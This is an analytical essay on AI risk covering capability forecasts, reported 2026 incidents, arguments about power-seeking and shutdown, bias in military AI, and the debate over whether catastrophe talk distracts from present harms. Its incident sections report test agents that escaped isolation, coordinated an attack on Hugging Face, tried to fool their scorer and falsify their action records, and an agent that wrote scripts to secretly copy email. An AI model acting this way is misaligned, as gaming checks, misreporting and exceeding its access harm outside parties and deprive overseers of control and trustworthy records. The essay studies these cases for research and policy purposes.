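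Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, objects that multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same amount doesn't always represent the same progress. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models are now well past that easy stretch, so it accounts for little of their recent progress.

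The date when AI could complete year-long software tasks depends heavily on how fast its time horizon doubles. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and a working year has 2,000 hours. Growing from 12 hours to 2,000 takes about 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would complete year-long software tasks half the time by the summer of 2028. If each takes seven months, it would do so in mid-2030. If the starting figure was 2.3 times too high, the earlier date would be only five months later. These rough estimates assume that the trend continues.

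It also assumes that the tasks resemble real work, which is more doubtful. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems with answers a computer can check, so progress in coding may not carry over to work that calls for judgment.

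Figures from inside OpenAI suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. That puts their horizon on real research at about three hours or less. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that charts like METR's overstate what AI can do by a wide and growing margin. AI is much less capable at messy work than the charts imply, but it is still improving quickly. The agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent.

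### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's idea, would be the shortest route to superintelligence. METR looked for signs of it at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

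Human researchers still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds evidence of acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

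Giannandrea's claim would be hard to defend now. Companies are using AI to speed up AI research, which gives a technological basis for taking the possibility seriously. Whether this leads to superintelligence within a few years depends largely on how soon models gain the judgment they still lack.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact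 non-public information.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer into passing them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Some falsification succeeded in about 7 percent of the transcripts, always on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people.

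The attack ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or services, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during security tests (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The cause was partly different from that of OpenAI's breaches. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by an employee of a security company, distinguishes models that got around their isolation from models whose testers had told them they were in a simulation while a real route to the internet was open. A model in the second situation may cause harm without knowingly crossing a boundary.

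Nobody outside the companies knows how common such behaviour is. Madison Mills of Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September, but "incident" can mean anything from a trivial rule violation to a break-in. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly reported 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

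OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. In late September it paused training of its most capable models, the second pause since July, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Anthropic said in an August 31 post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

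Stuart Russell described such cases in November as "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. They fit a UN scientific panel's definition, which covers any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The attack falls short of Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it was probably a "deviation", a harm people could contain.

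The attack shows that AI agents can take harmful real-world actions that nobody intended, and can cooperate in doing so. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence, because the agents sought access to computers as a means to a better score. But they showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. Some even ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, which a simple drive for self-preservation would not explain well.

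Agents also haven't shown that they can hold on to power. According to SuanNi in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR's earlier report on frontier risks found that agents could start small unauthorised operations but not hide them from a thorough investigation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she personally sees the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last. Her worry is reasonable if agents get better at hiding their actions faster than companies get better at detecting them, but we can't tell from one incident how fast either is improving.

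Ng calculated a less than 1 percent chance that other AI systems would fail to catch a dangerous one. In July, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. These agents were copies of a few models from one company, so rival systems might behave better, but the case gives little support for such a low estimate.

Human mistakes clearly contributed to the attack, as Yann LeCun said. But some researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Swoboda and colleagues examine the broader claim that fixing human failings would remove the existential risk. They argue that this is true but useless if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, because people would still need to study the worst scenarios to know which failings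 to fix.

### The case against power-seeking

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this means AI systems would seize it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

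Minor misalignment doesn't support that claim. A system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The failures that researchers cite often come from very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad argues that language models understand far more about what people want than such programs do. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds.

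The Hugging Face attack weakens this reply. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway. A model can evidently give the right answer in conversation and act against it during a long task. But breaking into a company to pass a test is very far from disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's main objection stands.

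Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. They define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do starting from it, averaged over the goals the agent might have. They show that situations with more options have at least as much power for most goals, where "most" means most of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the possible outcomes.

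In a toy case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room and choose between two outcomes there. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two outcomes in the room. Shutdown gets the top reward in two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. If the room contained 99 outcomes, staying on would be better in 99 percent of the possible assignments.

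Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people, since an agent devoted to human welfare would also achieve less while switched off. He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which an agent might count sheep for ever. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two outcomes, then by the same counting the agent would go to Dreamland in 80 percent of cases. So either developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour.

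His final objection is that shuffling rewards doesn't show how an agent acquires its values. Someone who helps an old woman across the street isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, and listing more crimes they could have committed doesn't make any of those crimes more likely. This seems right, and it makes the dispute an empirical one about how reliably training produces the values developers intend.

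The evidence that loss of control is a near danger is mixed. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected but was not sure that the cause was training meant to protect models from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without that access, explanations like OpenAI's will remain unconfirmed.

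### Would people stop it in time?

Even a system with a dangerous goal would have to keep people from stopping it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a doomsday computer. Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* makes the same point about the AI of 2026, which needs electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians, and in most scenarios would stop if it lost any of them.

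Swoboda and colleagues think later attempts to intervene are unlikely to succeed, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. Refusing to build one is more promising, but people would need to recognise the danger beforehand and agree to stop. New abilities can appear in AI models without warning, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

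Their reply about the later chances follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, because a machine that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything would outwit them. The reply applies much less to the systems in between, which might be dangerous and still easy to switch off. On the earlier chances, there is evidence from 2026 for both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause work, but only after their agents had caused harm, and each could resume when it chose. People were also slow to act. California alleges that when an agent escaped its test environment on September 20, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

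In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones, and that ordinary safeguards such as monitoring and restricted permissions could limit the damage.

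The poor results on open-ended tasks fit this view, and Kapoor told reporters they didn't surprise him. But slow adoption elsewhere doesn't slow the AI companies. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so they caused harm before any cautious hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust them.

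### When might it happen?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post from early 2026, extrapolates from METR's data, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* responds to METR's report on Anthropic. OpenAI has set itself a target. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

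| Forecaster | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | Around the end of 2027 | A scenario built on the authors' most likely year, not their median |
| Mowshowitz | AI that improves itself without people | Possibly before the end of 2027 | A "naive extrapolation" from one company's recent progress |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company's target |
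| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | Human-level AI | Median of about 2029 | Expects the present pace to slow in 2026 or 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Human-level AI | Median of 2047 | Only if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-level AI | Median of 2050 | Only if it arrives before 2100 |

Under the institute's demanding definition, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could transform AI research and still not qualify. The experts' median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Combined with the median date, that implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050.

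They answered before the Hugging Face attack and before METR's report on Anthropic, which Mowshowitz says led many people to shorten their forecasts. The institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Naam would reply that benchmarks are the wrong evidence, and OpenAI's internal figures partly support him.

None of these dates is a forecast of loss of control. Human-level AI might arrive and remain under control, while a less capable system could do great damage first. In the September essay that called for a slower pace, Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a "bounded" loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale, and it wouldn't require superintelligence. Some people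 suspected AI when several large American companies and the aviation regulator suffered outages in November, but investigators traced the outages to ordinary faults such as a software bug and a router installation.

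## Are bias and catastrophe separate problems?

People who argue over whether bias or catastrophe should come first often treat them as separate problems. In a 2023 CNN interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not think "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites his remark as an example of this division, which she considers mistaken. If she is right, there is less to dispute about priority, because work on one danger would also reduce the other. The dangers might overlap because one system can be both biased and deadly, because present harms can build up to a catastrophe, or because the same faults cause both.

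### When a weapon is biased

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined bias in autonomous weapons and targeting support systems in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025. The paper defines bias as an unintended, systemic and unfair leaning towards or against certain people. A weapon designed to look for only one type of enemy tank is not biased in this sense, because its makers intended that preference and it treats nobody unfairly.

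No sensor can detect that a person belongs to an armed group. Fighters in civil wars often wear no uniform, so developers have to rely on proxies such as using a prepaid phone or moving in a group of armed young men. A system that uses these proxies may mistake hunters, or men firing into the air in celebration, for fighters. It may also classify a disabled person who shouts or does not respond as hostile. If the media publish more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a system trained on those pictures may be more likely to classify Black people as threats.

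Accurate records can cause the same problem. Blanchard and Bruun point out in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that if an army has watched some places more closely, it will have attacked more targets there, so its data will make those places look more dangerous. Predictive policing in the Oakland simulation went wrong in much the same way.

Even a low error rate can put many civilians on a target list, because most people are not fighters. Suppose 100 fighters live among 10,000 men in a district, and a target profile fits 90 of the fighters and 2 percent of the other men. The system would flag 90 fighters and 198 civilians. In a similar district where hunting is common, the profile might fit 6 percent of the civilians, and the system would flag 594 of them and still only 90 fighters. These figures are invented, but they show how the same profile could endanger three times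 as many civilians in one community as in another.

A system can also fail to detect people. If its training images include nobody in a wheelchair, it may not recognise a wheelchair user as a person. If it estimates the number of civilians from phone activity, it will miss people without phones. A commander who relies on the estimate may then approve a strike that kills far more civilians than expected. Old data makes this worse because the share of people with disabilities can rise during a conflict, from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent, according to figures cited by SIPRI.

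Removing a bias doesn't always save lives. A weapon trained only on male fighters may overlook female ones. SIPRI leaves this case aside because the error poses no humanitarian risk. Correcting it would make the weapon deadlier to women. Making a hiring program fairer to women plainly improves it, but it is less obvious that a weapon improves when it finds more people to attack.

Nearly all of this is inference. SIPRI drew on existing literature, five interviews, and a workshop in Stockholm at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. In one case, a loitering munition held its fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people do not surrender in the same way everywhere. The objection is sensible, but the workshop did not measure how often a real weapon makes that mistake. Blanchard and Bruun call the humanitarian consequences of bias in military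 AI "relatively underexplored", although the harm from civilian systems is well documented. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) addresses the same gap, since the policy debate often mentions bias but rarely examines how it leads to harm. Human Rights Watch also argues partly from other AI technology when it writes that autonomous weapons "would likely be discriminatory".

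The inference is still reasonable, because military systems learn from examples and use proxies just as civilian ones do, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. Error rates for faces in clear photographs are a poor guide to the errors of a heat sensor on a drone. Even the 10 percent error rate that Israeli officers gave for Lavender is an overall figure, with no breakdown by age or disability. The officers' account offers some evidence about sex, since they said they mainly checked that a target was a man. If a system already marks too many civilian men as militants, that check will catch almost none of its mistakes.

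The Stop Killer Robots campaign objects more broadly to reducing people to data that others then use against them, which it calls "digital dehumanisation". Its *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) explains that an autonomous weapon senses a person only as data points, such as weight, heat and movement. The campaign places autonomous weapons at the severe end of a scale of harms from automated decisions. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when somebody collects personal data without informed consent and can end with an algorithm that targets people.

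Stop Killer Robots also argued, in a submission to the United Nations, that developers cannot eliminate bias and that using AI to apply force to people will inevitably harm marginalised groups most. SIPRI agrees that some bias will always remain. But marginalised groups won't necessarily be harmed most, because a system can be biased for or against a group. Newer language models often favour the applicants whom older ones put at a disadvantage, so only testing could show whom a particular weapon endangers most.

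The objection to dehumanisation would apply even to a weapon that made equally few mistakes with every group, so improving the data can't resolve it. Defenders of autonomous weapons could reply that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone as human either. The campaign's stronger point is that a person decides where to fire the shell, while a calculation determines whom an autonomous weapon attacks.

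Biased targeting therefore links discrimination to autonomous weapons, and an army that used one faulty system throughout a war could kill many people with it. The link between discrimination and loss of control is much weaker, because a weapon can misidentify farmers for years while its operators are still able to switch it off.

### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh connects bias and catastrophe in a different way. The *decisive* hypothesis, as she calls it, is that existential risk from AI comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the actions of a misaligned superintelligence. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until an event triggers a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

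Her example is a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too weak to stop.

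The scenario does not depend on superintelligence, so Andrew Ng's and Yann LeCun's reasons for dismissing a machine takeover don't refute it. But it is a poor illustration of small harms adding up, because losing 40 percent of jobs and a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids are both enormous shocks. Bias also has only a minor part in it. Kasirzadeh includes discrimination in her general list of AI's social risks, but in the scenario it appears only briefly, as discriminatory profiling by surveillance systems. She acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications.

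One of the two objections she considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but not that the world would fail to recover. Interconnection also helps countries share vaccines and food.

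The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor for early warning signs. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how to calculate the combined risk. Until somebody answers those questions, the hypothesis will be hard to test, because almost any new harm from AI could count as a step towards collapse.

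In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more modest claim. They borrow the idea of a *risk factor* from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe that would destroy humanity's future more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it could not cause one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments to develop or use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that present AI can act as a risk factor by changing who holds power and what people believe.

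One of their causal chains runs from social media to a pandemic. It begins with recommender systems, which select what users see and are often designed to keep them on a site as long as possible. That objective favours content that provokes strong emotions, especially anger. This link is fairly well supported, because companies choose the objective and can measure its effect on clicks.

The next link is from angry content to political polarisation and false beliefs. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite much research on this link but write only that social media has "arguably" driven the breakdown of shared understanding in the United States and elsewhere. Politicians and older media also divide people, so it is hard to say how much of the division AI has caused.

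Polarisation then weakens the response to a pandemic. Voters who distrust the other side elect representatives who won't compromise, and people who distrust the authorities may refuse masks, quarantine or vaccines. The waves of misinformation about COVID-19 make this plausible, and a worse response could lead to more deaths.

The weakest link is the last one, from a badly handled pandemic to an existential catastrophe. COVID-19 spread amid many false claims and killed millions of people, but it did not come close to ending civilisation. For mistrust to cause such a catastrophe, a disease would have to be deadly enough to threaten humanity's future but stoppable if people cooperated. Such a disease may be possible, particularly if somebody engineers it, but nobody knows how likely it is.

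A risk factor also matters only in proportion to the risk it increases. If the chance of an existential pandemic in the coming century were one in 10,000, and polarisation raised it by a tenth, polarisation would add one chance in 100,000. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report Ord's estimate that misaligned AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the same period. Raising that risk by a tenth would add one chance in 100, a thousand times as much. Ord's figure is a personal judgement that Ng would reject, but anyone who accepts it should worry more about another causal chain that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, in which rival countries or companies neglect safety because they are racing to build advanced AI.

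Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively reach a similar view by a different method. In their diagram of causes, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk, while government surveillance of citizens affects only one, a lasting repressive regime. They call conclusions from the diagram "speculative at best", since the number of arrows doesn't measure how strong each effect is.

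Neither chain starts with algorithmic bias, meaning unfair treatment of a group. A recommender system can divide a population without treating any group worse than another. A chain from bias to catastrophe would probably have to run through mistrust. For instance, parents whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of fraud have reason to doubt other officials, perhaps including those who ask them to accept a vaccine. That mistrust would be a further harm, but it is still very far from a global catastrophe. The accumulative argument links catastrophe to misinformation and cyberattacks much more convincingly than to biased lending or hiring.

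### The faults they share

The two problems overlap more clearly in how systems fail. The American hospital program that used cost as a stand-in for illness met its stated objective without doing what its developers wanted, and so did the simulated gardener with a bucket over its head.

The two problems differ when someone tries to correct them. Changing the label removed most of the hospital program's bias, and the program could not resist the change. The argument that people could lose control of AI assumes a system that would resist correction, so better objectives for today's prediction programs do not show that developers could correct a far more capable agent.

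It is also hard to see why AI systems do what they do. Language models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased hiring choices, and OpenAI had only a suspicion about why one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy email. Kasirzadeh notes that researchers first wanted interpretable models to address social risks, and that this work has led to *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by altering the models' internal activity. Safety researchers hope that similar tools will expose dangerous goals, though a concealed goal may be much harder to find than a model's representation of race.

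Weak accountability lets both kinds of fault persist. Blanchard and Bruun explain that responsibility for biased military AI is hard to assign because several organisations may supply the data, the algorithms change, and suppliers keep their software secret. Rejected job applicants have a similar problem when Workday says employers make the decisions. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to accept that OpenAI could redact what they published.

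### Would it be enough to curb human failings?

If human mistakes lie behind both dangers, it may seem unnecessary to study an AI takeover separately. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean limited knowledge, carelessness, selfishness and similar weaknesses, in organisations as well as in individuals. A developer may overlook a fault, a user may trust a system too much, or a regulator may favour one interest. They reconstruct the argument in five steps:

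1. AI can pose an existential risk only if people fail in some way.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing those failings.
4. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need for such spending. Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved more carefully, but they doubt steps 1 and 5.

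They object to step 1 by imagining researchers who work separately and do nothing wrong individually, but whose discoveries become dangerous when combined. A defender of step 1 could call the researchers' lack of coordination a collective failing, but that would stretch the term so far that step 1 becomes trivial.

Their objection to step 5 is more damaging. They argue that people may need takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter, and the Hugging Face attack illustrates this. Giving agents impossible tasks was a human mistake, but a company that had never considered what agents might do to fool a scorer would have had little reason to think it dangerous. Step 5 also includes no reason why society couldn't pay for both kinds of work. Anyone who argues that this would cost too much would have to show it.

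Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong, which is a reason to doubt human judgement. And if a superintelligence did pose an existential risk, people would probably have only one chance to respond correctly.

Step 2 also has a weakness, which is that even if a catastrophe required some human failing, making people somewhat more careful might not make it much less likely. A company could close nine of ten gaps in a test environment and still lose control of an agent that finds the tenth. The argument gives good reason to fix ordinary carelessness without waiting for agreement about superintelligence, but it doesn't justify ending the study of the worst cases.

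### Remedies for both, and for one

Some measures would help against both bias and loss of control, while others would do almost nothing for one of them.

| Measure | Effect on bias | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can reveal unequal results between groups | Can reveal agents that break rules or hide their actions |
| Incident reporting | Can show a pattern that no single victim would see | Can warn other companies of a dangerous behaviour |
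| Liability | Lets victims claim damages | Deters smaller accidents, but nobody could pay for an extinction |
| Tools for inspecting a model's internals | Can locate and reduce the influence of race or gender | Might reveal a dangerous goal |
| Cleaner or more representative training data | Reduces errors that come from missing or prejudiced examples | Probably little |
| Different cut-offs for different groups | Can even out some kinds of error | None |
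| Restricting dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks | Almost none | Limits the damage a system can do |
| Stronger isolation during tests | None | Makes it harder for agents to reach outside computers |

Swoboda and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some work, such as cleaning training data, may serve only one aim. A company could remove every prejudiced sentence from its data and still train an agent that cheats on its tasks, and an agent that can't write malicious code may still reject loan applicants unfairly.

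Even a measure that helps with both problems, such as auditing, involves different work for each. An auditor checking for bias needs many similar decisions about different people, while one checking for loss of control needs long records of what an agent did when it had the chance to misbehave. A law that only requires "an audit" could therefore satisfy one group of campaigners and do nothing for the other. Both kinds of auditor face a serious difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran questioned usually did recognise tests. Research on tests that models can't recognise would help both kinds of auditor.

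Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing the incident. Hugging Face could see that intruders had entered its computers, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program treated someone else better. A reporting scheme that relies on complaints will miss most bias, so companies would also have to publish results by group.

Kasirzadeh recommends combining two kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, she wants central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants separate bodies to watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. This division also makes sense for bias, because an employment regulator is better placed than a nuclear-style inspectorate to judge a hiring program.

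Some remedies for one danger could make another worse. When a company publishes its model's parameters, outsiders can check the model for bias and correct it, but the company can no longer stop anyone from removing the safeguards on dangerous capabilities. An army that wants its targeting software to recognise disabled people and ethnic minorities needs more data about them, and the same data could help a government keep those groups under surveillance.

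## Does concern about catastrophe take attention and resources from present harms?

Remedies for present and future AI harms can compete even when they don't conflict, because they all need money, skilled staff and legislators' time. The *distraction argument* is the claim that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. It spread in 2023, after the open letters about pausing AI and about extinction, and people still make it. Many of its supporters and many of its critics offered no evidence about what the talk had displaced.

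### What the critics fear

The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the conversation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

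The editorial warned of an arms race in AI-powered weapons, so it did not deny that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. But it concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" were not constructive. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply that quotes this passage, points out that the question had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. This also worried the critics, because a president or prime minister has limited time for AI.

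The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender put more of the blame on companies' research. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accuse corporate laboratories of publishing "pseudoscientific research reports" that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They write that AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Bender made a similar complaint to the BBC in 2026, saying that companies tell people to "look over here" rather than at environmental damage and exploited labour (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

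According to Swoboda and colleagues, David Thorstad argued in a 2024 blog post that politicians use existential risk to draw attention away from their failure to deal with AI's present problems, and that companies use it to look responsible.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the science writer Philip Ball restated the argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Ball accepts that Coxon was sincere, but agrees with the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe that claims about extinction can act as a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball thinks the dangers they can obscure include fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and deepfakes that subvert elections.

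Ball adds that stories about rogue machines put responsibility in the wrong place. Many reports said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they attacked Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. This criticism of the language is fair, but OpenAI did not avoid blame for long, because California is using the idea of loss of control in its lawsuit to hold the company responsible.

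Others make milder claims that are compatible with doing some work on catastrophe. The bioethicist Jecker (2024) argues that existential risk diverts attention because it makes headlines. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets too much attention while capable models already need urgent governance.

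The distraction argument depends on a causal claim, that present harms would have received more attention or money if people had talked less about catastrophe. Showing that a company benefits from such talk doesn't establish this. The claim could be true even if the danger of catastrophe were real and nobody were acting in bad faith, because people have limited attention and take cues from one another about what matters. If newspapers cover extinction, ministers will be asked about it, and their officials will prepare answers.

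### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
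2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The seven researchers ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention or resources from present harms.

They find no evidence that the warnings caused the investment boom, and they also argue that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. The second point is weak because investors mostly pay for products rather than audits. If the warnings did attract investment, they could have put more biased products on the market.

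Swoboda and colleagues accept that technology executives are prominent, but attribute this to their money and power. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. That makes it doubtful that talk of extinction gave technology executives their influence, but it doesn't answer Nature's complaint that the debate left other people out. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that companies may distract from present harms when they push for self-regulation, and blame the profit motive for this.

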